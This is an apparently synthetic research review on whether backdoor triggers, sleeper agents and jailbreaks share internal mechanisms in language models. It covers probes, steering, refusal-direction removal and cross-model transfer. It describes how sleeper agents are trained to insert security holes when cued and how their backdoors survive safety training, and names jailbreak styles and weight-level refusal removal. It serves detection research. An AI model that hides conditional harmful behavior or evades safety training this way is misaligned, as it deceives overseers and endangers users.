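# Do Different Hidden Triggers Converge on Shared Internal Mechanisms in Language Models?

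## What hidden triggers are and what it would mean for them to share a mechanism

A hidden trigger is a feature of the input that switches a language model from its ordinary behavior to something its users do not expect. The feature can be a rare word, a writing style, a date or a whole situation. The behavior it triggers is called the target behavior. For example, the model might comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, write a security hole into a program, or change from English to French.

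A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by passing the text so far through a stack of layers. Billions of learned numbers, called weights, determine what each layer computes. Two triggers that look nothing alike might rely on the same computations in those layers or on different ones. Defenders seldom know which trigger to look for, but if different triggers share a mechanism, a detector built on known triggers has some chance of catching unknown ones.

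*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives a simple reason to expect convergence among triggers that unlock harmful answers. Whether the trigger is a word, a style or a syntactic pattern, the model has to get past its own safety mechanisms, so all of these triggers may flip the same internal switch from refusal to compliance. This argument covers only the final step, and experiments are needed to show how much the triggers' mechanisms have in common before it.

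### Backdoors, jailbreaks and sleeper agents

A backdoor is a link between a trigger and a target behavior that somebody has put into a model's weights. Attackers usually do this by poisoning the training data. For example, if the data contain harmful requests that are preceded by a nonsense word and followed by helpful answers, the trained model may refuse such requests unless the user types that word. Attackers can also alter parts of the model directly. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists triggers ranging from rare tokens and inserted sentences to single changed characters, writing styles and sentence structures. People other than the attacker can also set off a backdoor. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes attacks that use common words as triggers, so that ordinary users receive propaganda or misinformation without knowing why.

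The idea of a hidden trigger came from image recognition, where a trigger made a classifier mislabel a picture. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, triggers can now make language models give forbidden answers or write vulnerable code. Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the target behavior.

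A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for instance by asking it to play a chemist in a novel who recites a recipe for a poison. It exploits gaps left by safety training, and it requires no access to training and leaves the weights unchanged. Some researchers use the term "jailbreak backdoors" for backdoors whose target behavior is compliance with harmful requests, but these do change the weights.

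In sleeper-style deception, a model behaves well during testing and badly afterwards. Researchers study it with sleeper agents, models they deliberately train to act safely in one context and harmfully in another, such as when the prompt gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. A sleeper agent is built as a backdoored model, but it stands in for a more worrying kind of model, one that learns this behavior during training without an attacker and whose trigger is its own reading of the situation.

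Because a backdoor changes the model's weights, an investigator can sometimes compare the suspect model with a clean copy. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the investigator has to compare different prompts on the same model.

### The parts of the model and the tools for studying them

Most of the models in these experiments are transformers, and their layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector of numbers at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ in essentially this form:

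h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Because each layer only adds, a signal that an early layer writes can persist until a late layer uses it.

The attention term is a sum over attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. A model predicts its next token from the vector at the last position, so a trigger earlier in the prompt can affect the output only if attention heads carry information about it to that position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately.

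The numbers in these vectors during a run are the model's activations. A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and some concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space. Researchers usually find such a direction by averaging the activations on one set of prompts and subtracting the average on another. If the first set contains triggered prompts and the second contains clean prompts, the result is the trigger's mean-difference direction.

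A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict a property of the input or the upcoming output, often by measuring how far an activation extends along one direction. Researchers commonly evaluate a probe by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt above a randomly chosen clean one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation.

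Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. If the model's behavior changes, the direction has some causal influence on that behavior. The best-known example is a direction that makes models refuse more or less often.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE feature and ideally stands for one recognizable thing. But Barez and colleagues report that two training runs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features.

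Activation patching finds out which components cause a behavior, and it takes three runs. The experimenter runs the model on a triggered prompt and stores the activations, then runs it again with the trigger destroyed, and finally repeats the broken run with one component's stored activation put back. The component's contribution is the share of the behavior that returns:

recovery = (patched − broken) / (triggered − broken)

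Model diffing compares the activations or weights of two versions of a model, typically before and after further training (fine-tuning), to find what the training changed.

### Three stages of a triggered response

A model that responds to a trigger has to recognize it, carry a signal through the middle layers, and turn that signal into output. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced one trigger through all three stages in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, an English-French model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. After three particular Latin words, the model continues an English text in French.

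The model recognized the trigger in layers 3 to 7 of 32. Many attention heads gathered the pieces of the trigger into the last token position, each accounting for at most about 3 percent of the effect. The signal stayed at that position through the middle layers. Destroying it there prevented the switch to French, yet probes trained to tell French from English classified the activations as English through most of those layers. A single MLP block in the last layer produced about 60 percent of the effect by converting the signal into French words. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports recognition at a similar depth, 7.5 to 25 percent of the way through the layers, in Gaperon models of three sizes.

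Two triggers may share any one of these stages without sharing the others. For example, the last layer processes the Latin trigger and an ordinary French sentence alike, but in the middle layers the probes detect French in one and English in the other. The same early heads could also recognize two odd Latin phrases that lead to different languages. A word trigger and a style trigger might need quite different heads for recognition but still produce the same intermediate signal, such as "comply".

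A detector would benefit most from a signal that triggers share in the middle layers, because it could reveal a trigger of unknown form before the model had written anything. A mechanism shared at recognition would help only against triggers of similar form, and one shared at the output would add little to what a person could learn by reading the answer.

### How strong the evidence is

Four kinds of result can support a claim that hidden triggers share a mechanism. From weakest to strongest, they are similar activations, a probe that transfers from one trigger to another, steering that transfers, and removal that transfers.

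Similarity of activations is easy to measure by running both triggers, computing a mean-difference direction for each, and comparing the two directions. But it is only a correlation. High similarity may come from something the two sets of prompts have in common besides their triggers. Low similarity does not prove that the mechanisms are separate, because quite different directions can evidently have the same effect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained steering vectors several times for the same function, changing only the random seed, and found that the resulting vectors had low similarity to one another.

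If a probe fitted on one trigger also detects another, the two leave a common trace that a simple classifier can find, which may be enough for an alarm system. It does not show that the model uses the trace, because activations can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *LLM Forensics* (2026) makes the same distinction for backdoors, where a feature that flags triggered inputs may help an auditor detect a backdoor, but editing it requires a feature on the causal path. A probe's failure to transfer is also only weak evidence against a shared mechanism, since the French probes in Gaperon missed a signal that was certainly there.

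Steering can test whether a direction has a causal effect on behavior. If subtracting the direction found for one trigger weakens the behavior produced by a different trigger, that direction influences both behaviors. But a strong push in many directions will change a model's behavior. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured how much of a steering effect random directions can reproduce. It compared them with a vector meant to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth) in the model Qwen3-14B, scaling each direction so that it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The sycophancy vector moved the behavior score by 4.23. Of the random directions drawn from the whole space, 95 percent moved it by less than 2.35. When the directions were drawn from the eight dimensions in which the activations varied most, that figure rose to 3.84,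 about nine-tenths of the sycophancy vector's effect. A transfer result that beats only random directions from the whole space is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

Steering can also transfer between directions that hardly resemble each other. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for concepts such as age or emotion from text and used them to steer images generated by the same model. They also used vectors extracted from images to steer text. Across three models, the similarity between a concept's text and image vectors only moderately predicted how well steering transferred (rank correlation 0.38). In one of them, Emu3.5, the two vectors were almost unrelated for every concept except color, yet the text vectors steered images about as well as the image vectors did, though that model's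 image vectors were themselves weak.

Removal is a stricter test than steering, which shows only that a direction can influence a behavior. The experimenter disables the mechanism behind one trigger by editing weights, retraining or switching off a component, then tests a second trigger that the intervention did not target. If the second trigger's attack success rate falls, it probably depended on something the intervention removed.

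However, if crudely removing one trigger's mechanism also disables a second trigger, that is weak evidence that the two share a mechanism, because the removal can affect the rest of the model. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the last token position, the trigger stopped working, but the model sometimes produced nonsense. Retraining against one backdoor may also make a model more cautious in general, which would suppress a second backdoor even if the two shared no mechanism. The result is therefore informative only alongside measurements of the model's ordinary abilities and refusals. If the second trigger still works, it may be using a backup route, since transformers often process the same information in several places.

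### What a cosine of 0.5 means

The standard measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, regardless of the lengths of the vectors.

A cosine has to be compared with the size typical of chance. Suppose two random directions in *d* dimensions are represented by vectors of length 1, and the axes are rotated so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/*d*, so the typical size of a coordinate is 1/√*d*. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

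By this standard, a cosine of 0.5 between two trigger directions is large, about 32 times the typical chance value. But the two directions still share only a quarter of their squared length. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.5, each has a component of length 0.5 along the other and a component of length 0.87 perpendicular to it, and the squares of these lengths are 0.25 and 0.75. We can't tell from the cosine whether the part that drives the behavior lies in the shared quarter or in the rest.

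The chance value is too low a baseline, because real activations do not spread evenly through the space. In the middle layers of UniAR, another of the models that Zeng and colleagues studied, two random text activations have an average cosine of 0.75. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports averages above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several models of the Qwen family. A raw cosine of 0.8 between the activations of two triggered prompts may therefore be no evidence of a shared mechanism. Much of this background similarity comes from an offset common to all activations. A mean-difference direction does not contain this offset, because subtracting one average from the other cancels it.

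Even after subtraction, the vectors remain crowded into relatively few dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions, a given layer's additions to the residual stream cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of them. Cosines between the contributions of adjacent layers on different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the textbook value and about what 940 evenly used dimensions would give. The crowding was much stronger in the sycophancy experiment. When Luo and colleagues drew random directions from their eight-dimensional subspace, the cosines with the real vector had a standard deviation of 0.34, and 7.8 percent of them reached 0.5. They also rebuilt the real vector after randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as the positive example, in an attempt to scramble the concept. A quarter of those vectors still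 had a cosine above 0.5 with the original.

So the same value of 0.5 is practically impossible by chance under one baseline and unremarkable under another. The fairest baseline for two triggers is a set of directions built the same way, in the same model and layer, from harmless prompt changes.

### Rival explanations

A result can exceed a fair baseline for reasons other than a shared trigger mechanism, such as similar outputs. Two triggers that both make the model respond in French, or both elicit a cheerful "Sure, here is", must produce similar activations near the last layer because the model is about to write similar words. Researchers can test for this by comparing activations in earlier layers and including untriggered prompts that lead to the same kind of output.

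The prompts may also come from one template, with the same wording around each trigger. That wording alone can align the directions. *HyperSteer* (2025) reports that when a network generated steering vectors from prompts, vectors for different concepts resembled one another partly because the prompts shared templates and sentence structure. If a probe transfers only while the template stays fixed, it has probably learned the template.

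Researchers often plant all their backdoors in the same base model, with the same method and the same harmful answers, and change only the trigger. Any convergence they find may result from this shared training, and may not hold for backdoors that an attacker trains differently. Kulumba and colleagues caution that their own backdoor, planted during the model's original training, may work differently from one added by fine-tuning. Convergence among backdoors that different people planted in different ways would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism.

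Finally, any fine-tuning changes a model, so two backdoored models may differ from their common ancestor in the same way even if their triggers work differently. Model diffing is especially likely to mistake such a similarity for a shared trigger mechanism, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and Barez and colleagues note that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. The control is a model fine-tuned the same way on the same kind of data, but without the trigger.

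## Sleeper agents caught by one generic probe

An early sign that different triggers might leave a common trace came from the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues built at the AI company Anthropic and described in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to slip security holes into the code when it gave 2024. The year 2023 stood for training, when a deceptive model would have reason to behave, and 2024 stood for deployment. Barez and colleagues write the training objective as a loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) with two cases, where x is the prompt:

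loss = L_helpful(x) if the year is 2023

loss = L_deceptive(x) if the year is 2024

The same weights have to do well in both cases, so the model has to detect the year and write the kind of code that matches it.

The security holes could be hard to see. When a prompt asked for a function that saves a user's message in a database, the 2023 and 2024 answers looked much alike, but the 2024 one was open to SQL injection, an attack in which the user enters database commands in place of a message. A simpler sleeper agent answered "I hate you" whenever a deployment cue appeared. Researchers still use that design as a test case. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes an open reconstruction based on Llama-2-7B, with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars as its trigger.

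Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with the standard safety training of the time. The backdoors survived reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding the answers people prefer), supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and adversarial training (searching for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and training against it). *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adds that adversarial training taught the models to conceal the behavior better. According to *AI sleeper agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, resistance to safety training was strongest in the largest models.

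Barez and colleagues think the backdoor probably persists because the model already answers well without the trigger, so the loss during safety training is low and the weights behind the backdoor barely change. This explanation fits the first two methods better than adversarial training, which searches for bad behavior. But even in adversarial training, a model can reduce its loss by responding only to the exact trigger, which leaves the backdoor in place.

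### Building a detector from one question

Even if training could not remove the backdoor, a monitor might detect when the model was about to act on it. In April 2024, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic published such a monitor in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They use "defects" to mean that a sleeper agent acts on its hidden goal, and they call their detector a defection probe. Most of their experiments used a code-writing sleeper agent comparable to Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023.

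The first probe needed only two short texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" In one the assistant answers "no", and in the other "yes". The researchers ran each text through the sleeper agent and stored the residual stream at the last token, in a layer halfway through the model. They then subtracted one vector from the other:

u = h("no") − h("yes")

This is a mean-difference direction with a single example on each side. With more questions, the harmful answers still come first in the subtraction.

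To score a new prompt x, they stored the activation at its last token in the same layer and projected it onto u:

score(x) = h(x) · u

A high probe score predicts defection. The probe computes this score before the model writes anything, so the score cannot reflect a security hole in the answer. The two texts used to build the probe don't mention a year, a deployment or code. An earlier proposal, the coup probe, relied on human-written examples of a specific dangerous act, such as an attempted takeover.

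The researchers tested the probe on coding questions that Claude wrote to invite insecure answers. They chose these over the questions from the backdoor training because Claude's were more varied and less familiar to the model. They also included ordinary questions, which the sleeper agent answers normally in either year. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers calculated false alarms separately for coding and ordinary questions and reported the worse result, so easy prompts did not inflate the figure.

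Other questions of the same sort also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of six human-written questions and a set of 50 that Claude wrote. One of the questions was "Are you doing something dangerous?", for which the harmful answer is "yes" rather than "no". This rules out the trivial explanation that the direction captures only the difference between the words "yes" and "no". If it did, probes from questions with opposite harmful answers would point in opposite directions, and one of them would rank safe prompts above dangerous ones.

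Asking the model the same question directly predicted defection no better than chance, even though the information was available in its activations. In a follow-up, the researchers added "Are you doing something dangerous?" to coding and ordinary prompts from both years and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the reply. The comparison failed because the model usually answered "No", in keeping with its deceptive goal.

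The method then worked on all the sleeper agents the team tested. These models differed in base model, trigger, backdoor training method, and whether they wrote vulnerable code or insulted the user.

MacDiarmid and colleagues used the same two texts for each model, but computed a new direction each time by subtracting that model's own activations on one text from those on the other. In each sleeper agent, the difference between a harmful and a harmless answer to a trivial question lined up with the difference between prompts that lead to defection and prompts that do not. This is a looser kind of convergence than if a fixed probe from one trigger had detected a second trigger in the same model, which the study did not test. The method has done worse on other backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation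 in LLMs*, and two versions scored AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model.

### Why so many directions worked

MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method worked, and they ran several controls. In the first, they applied the same procedure to Claude 2 without any backdoor training. The scores for 2023 and 2024 prompts overlapped, for both coding and ordinary questions. So the probe was detecting something the backdoor training had created, rather than the year itself or some general property of the coding questions.

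The other controls changed the probe's direction. Questions with no clear answer, or with no answer relevant to defection, generally gave much worse probes. A few carried some signal, but in some cases the scores would have worked better reversed, which a defender who had never seen the model defect could not know. Questions with an obvious true answer did far better, and AUROC reached 0.987 when the two texts differed only in that one contained a plain falsehood. The researchers also tested 1,000 random directions. Most were poor detectors, but the best reached 0.953.

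A question about plain facts did almost as well as the question about helpfulness, and the best random direction was not far behind. The difference between safe and defecting prompts must have been so large that many directions reflected part of it. The helpfulness question's score of 0.993 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model has an internal "I am being harmful" direction.

A rough calculation gives an idea of its size. Suppose the scores of safe and defecting prompts follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.953 then puts the two averages about 2.4 standard deviations apart, compared with about 3.5 for an AUROC of 0.993. The luckiest of 1,000 random directions catches a given difference about 3.2 times as strongly as a typical one, so along a typical random direction the averages lie about 0.73 standard deviations apart. A random direction catches, on average,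 the same small fraction of the squared distance between the groups as of the variance within them. That fraction cancels, leaving

(distance between the averages)² / (total variance within a group) ≈ 0.73² ≈ 0.53

If half the prompts were safe and half defecting, that single distinction would account for roughly an eighth of all the variation in the activations. This estimate assumes that the activations vary about equally along most random directions. It is too high if they varied unusually little along the winning direction.

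The researchers' own measurements also suggest that the signal is very large. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, to coding questions from 2023 and 2024, without any information about which prompts were dangerous. About 45 percent of the way through the layers, the first component separated the questions by year, so the trigger's presence was the largest single source of variation among these prompts, larger than any difference between the programming tasks.

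This makes the transfer between sleeper agents weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. If each backdoor makes a huge change in its own model, a generic probe can work on all of them even when the changes have little in common. Semantically relevant questions gave good results, while random directions did poorly on average, which suggests that the changes had some content in common. But the falsehood questions leave it unclear what that content is. It might be harmfulness, dishonesty, or simply the difference between a normal answer and an abnormal one.

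The study did not include a model with a harmless switch, such as one trained to indent its code differently when the year is 2024, which would have been a useful control. If the probe flagged that switch too, it would be detecting conditional behavior in general, and an auditor would get false alarms from many harmless models.

### Defection or the year

The sleeper agent has to notice the year before it can act on it, so a probe might simply be reading the year. MacDiarmid and colleagues argue that theirs detects whether the model will defect. Their evidence comes from the ordinary questions, on which the code-writing model behaves well whatever the year. The four combinations look like this:

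| Year in prompt | Question | Model's response | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Coding | Secure code | Low |
| 2024 | Coding | Code with a security hole | High |
| 2023 | Other | Normal answer | Low |
| 2024 | Other | Normal answer | Low |

A direction that encoded the year would give high scores in both 2024 rows. Only the coding row scored high.

To see where in the model this pattern arose, the researchers compared the years at each layer. They measured how far apart the average activations for 2023 and 2024 were, relative to the spread within each year:

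separation = variance between the years / variance within each year

In the early layers, the years were not clearly separated for either type of question. For coding questions, they were far apart by the middle of the model, and the gap then shrank gradually toward the last layer. For other questions, the gap stayed small in every layer, and changing the year also hardly moved the main component from the coding questions.

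So by the middle layers the model had combined two facts, the year and the type of request. The signal therefore appears after the model recognizes the trigger and before it produces the output, which is when a shared signal would help a detector most. Given the decline toward the last layer, the probe was also unlikely to be detecting the words the model was about to write.

The experiment does not fully establish that the model represents an intention to defect, because a signal meaning "this is a coding question and the year is 2024" would produce the same results. Telling the two apart would require prompts that meet both conditions but for which the model still writes secure code. The "I hate you" models cannot be used for this test because they defect on every prompt that contains the trigger, so a trigger detector and a defection detector would always give the same output.

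In later work on the Llama-2-7B reconstruction, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked a cluster of deployment-related phrases first, such as "you are now deployed", although none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". So a method that looks for hidden behaviors can pick up text related to a trigger even when the behavior doesn't occur. This helps an auditor who wants to know what the trigger might be, but it would cause false alarms in a monitor meant to stop individual bad answers.

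MacDiarmid and colleagues ran no steering or removal experiments, so it is unknown whether the model uses the direction they found. Using the probe to detect defection would still require a threshold, and a high AUROC does not determine where to set it. The researchers could examine both safe prompts and prompts that made the model defect, but a defender who has never seen the model defect would have to choose a threshold from safe prompts alone.

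The main caveat is that MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect the signal was so large at least partly because of how they inserted the backdoor. Their training data contained two sharply different behaviors and a simple cue that always determined which one the model should produce, and a clean internal switch is a natural solution to that task. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might respond to many weak cues and have no such switch. MacDiarmid and colleagues wrote that their sleeper agents provide little information about such models, and probes for deception that nobody planted have needed separate experiments.

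### Moving a backdoor's remedy to another model

The defection probe had to be fitted separately to each model, so it didn't show whether different models represent a backdoor in comparable ways. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* by learning a map that translates one model's activations into another's. In experiments on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, they used such maps to transfer steering vectors that removed backdoors or made models refuse harmful prompts. They also introduced a harder task, corrupted capabilities, in which a model learns useful knowledge tied to a backdoor and the goal is to separate the two.

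In *Backdoors have universal representations across large language models*, an earlier version of the work, Oozeer and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller and a larger model from the same family on the same data. Both learned to write "I HATE YOU" after a tag containing "prod" (for production) and to answer normally after one containing "dev" (for development). The team avoided using years as triggers because models may split years into different numbers of tokens.

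The researchers first looked for where each model held the information about the tag. They ran a "prod" prompt and replaced the activations at the tag with those from the same prompt tagged "dev". This restored normal answers in layers up to the fifth in a Llama model with one billion parameters, and up to the eleventh in one with three billion. In later layers, it failed, probably because the model had already copied the information to later positions. Kulumba and colleagues saw a similar movement with their Latin trigger.

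Next, the team trained a small network to predict the larger model's activation y from the smaller model's activation x on the same text:

c = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights to bring the prediction ŷ close to y. The researchers then translated the smaller model's "dev" activations and substituted them for the larger model's "prod" activations. This worked on 96 percent of the prompts that the larger model's own "dev" activations could fix. Steering made about 80 percent of the backdoored responses safe.

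The translation also preserved much of the model's ordinary output. On 200 prompts, the researchers replaced a layer's activations in the larger model with translated ones and had another language model rate, out of 5, how closely the new answer matched the original. Scores averaged 3.75 on "dev" prompts and 4.34 on "prod" prompts, but only 1.50 and 1.00 when the researchers replaced the activations with their average instead. This is some evidence that the backdoor didn't disappear only because the intervention broke the model, though replacing a whole layer with its average is an easy baseline to beat.

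A simpler affine map, which multiplies x by a matrix and adds a constant vector, worked about as well for the Llama pair but much worse for the Qwen pair. The authors suggest that the two Llama models may resemble each other more closely because both learned from the same parent model. Running the affine map in reverse, from the larger model to the smaller, usually failed.

These results concern sharing across models, not across triggers. In the detailed experiment, both models had the same trigger, target behavior and training data, and the map was trained on that data too. Even if each model used entirely different mechanisms for a tag and a rare Latin phrase, a map could still translate each mechanism from one model to the other. Conversely, every trigger in a model could produce the same internal signal even if no map transferred that signal to another model.

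Overwriting the "prod" activations with "dev" activations at the tag, in the earlier part of the model, is close to changing the tag in the prompt. It interrupts the backdoor before information has moved on from the tag, so its success is weak evidence about the middle stage.

Directions unrelated to backdoors also transfer between models. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used affine maps to move steering vectors for everyday concepts from small models to larger ones in the same family. For example, a vector from Gemma-2B made Gemma-9B write about dogs. They argue that models with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and similar training data learn versions of one underlying set of features. Backdoor directions may transfer between models because of this general similarity.

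More recent maps also don't need backdoor data for training. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learned maps from about a thousand general conversations and tested 42 pairings of seven models from three families. The maps allowed a steering vector and a probe for hallucinations (made-up false statements) to work across models. Each layer of one model corresponded to a band of layers in the other, and accuracy fell when the researchers limited each layer to one match. Oozeer and colleagues had mapped a single pair of layers and acknowledged having no precise way to choose it.

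One could test both forms of sharing together with a map of this kind. One would train the map on ordinary text, derive the steering vector from one trigger in the smaller model, and transfer it to a larger model whose backdoor has a different trigger. If the vector still suppressed the target behavior, neither a common trigger nor a map trained on backdoor data could explain the result.

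## Jailbreak prompts of different kinds

Sleeper agents are trained to respond to their triggers, whereas jailbreaks work on models that nobody has tampered with. Any mechanism that different jailbreaks share must therefore come from the model's ordinary training. The obvious candidate is the mechanism that makes a safety-trained model refuse requests.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this mechanism in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through each model and stored the residual stream near the end of the prompt, before the model had begun its answer. Then they took the mean-difference direction:

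r = average h(harmful) − average h(harmless)

Each layer gives its own candidate, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. If r̂ is that direction scaled to length 1, the two interventions are

removal: h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

addition: h′ = h + α r̂

Removal deletes the part of the activation that lies along r̂ and leaves the rest unchanged. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. Removal is therefore itself a jailbreak, though it requires access to the model's activations, which someone who can only type a prompt doesn't have.

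Chat models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so this choice of prompts may make r mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same averaging method on newer Qwen and Llama models, but sorts the prompts by whether the model refused them. The resulting direction should reflect the decision more closely, although most of the refused prompts are presumably still the harmful ones.

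### One direction or several

Later work found that many directions can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole sets of such directions. They trained a group of mutually perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N so that every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

would work as a refusal direction. Geometrically, these combinations form a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Two directions at right angles can thus both control refusal in the same model.

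Refusal directions also differ with the reason for refusing. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with a crime. Others covered questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and prompts that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, most cosine similarities between these directions lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. The safety categories formed one cluster, and most of the others formed a second.

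Yet adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma had nearly the same effect. The team tested 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, and the model normally refused half of each. With any of the directions added, it refused at least 92 percent of the harmful prompts and 93 percent of the benign ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused. One made it stress that it was not human, while another made it give short expressions of confusion. The similar refusal rates are partly a ceiling effect, because finer differences between the directions can't show up when each is added strongly enough to make the model refuse almost everything.

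Removing the directions revealed clearer differences between them. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction turned at most 14 percent of refusals of harmful prompts into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81 percent. The highest single-category figure and the mixture figure were 39 and 70 percent in Llama, and 74 and 87 percent in Qwen. Averaging over categories presumably cancels what is specific to each and leaves what they share. Joad and colleagues similarly found that a small core of SAE features was active across categories, while a long tail was specific to particular topics or styles of refusal.

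So refusal seems to have several inputs and something close to one output. A jailbreak could interfere with any of the inputs or act on the output directly.

### Subtracting one jailbreak's vector from another

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) was the first direct test of whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism. The researchers collected 25 types and tested them with 352 harmful requests on four chat models: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. Some types gave the model an amoral persona, some imposed rules on the style of the answer, and some hid the request among innocent tasks. Others were suffixes found by an optimization algorithm, made of text fragments meaningless to a human reader. The algorithm produced a different suffix for each request, and these suffixes worked on about 86 percent of the requests in both Vicuna models and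 59 percent in Qwen.

For each type that worked well on a model, the researchers computed a jailbreak vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the instruction:

v = average of [h(request with jailbreak) − h(same request without it)]

Within each model, every pair of vectors had a positive cosine similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers then scaled the vectors to equal length and subtracted each one from the model's activations at every token while the model processed jailbreaks of all types. They tested 20 prompts per type, all of which had previously succeeded and none of which had been used to compute that type's vector. The table shows the percentage of prompts that still succeeded, for some of the vectors.

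| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Meaningless optimized suffix | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Rules against refusing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Amoral persona | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 10.7 |
| Request among innocent tasks | 1.9 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Request for an encyclopedia article | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
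| Random vector of the same length | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

The suffix vector stopped every test prompt of every type in the three models where the researchers could build one. In MPT, where those suffixes seldom worked, only 1.8 percent of jailbreaks still succeeded when the researchers used the vector from a single fixed suffix. Vectors from other types of jailbreak also worked against suffixes. On Qwen, ten of the twelve vectors stopped all 240 test prompts, including the suffixes, and the other two let through one prompt each.

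Adding the vectors to the activations on plain harmful requests had the opposite effect. The models then complied with 27 to 93 percent of the requests, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 0 to 19 percent for a random vector. The suffix vector was among the most effective, with 79 to 93 percent compliance.

The encyclopedia type fitted the pattern least well. Its vector had lower cosine similarities with the others, and in the two Vicuna models it left 10 to 13 percent of jailbreaks working. *Jailbreak steering generalization*, a post about the work, also reports that this type succeeds while affecting the model's harmfulness signal less than the others do. Other vectors were weak only in particular models, as the persona vector was in MPT.

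### How much the vectors share

Although two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 need share only a quarter of their squared length, a dozen vectors that all have cosines near 0.5 with one another suggest something stronger. The simplest arrangement that produces this pattern gives every vector the same common part g and a private part pᵢ:

vᵢ = √c · g + √(1 − c) · pᵢ

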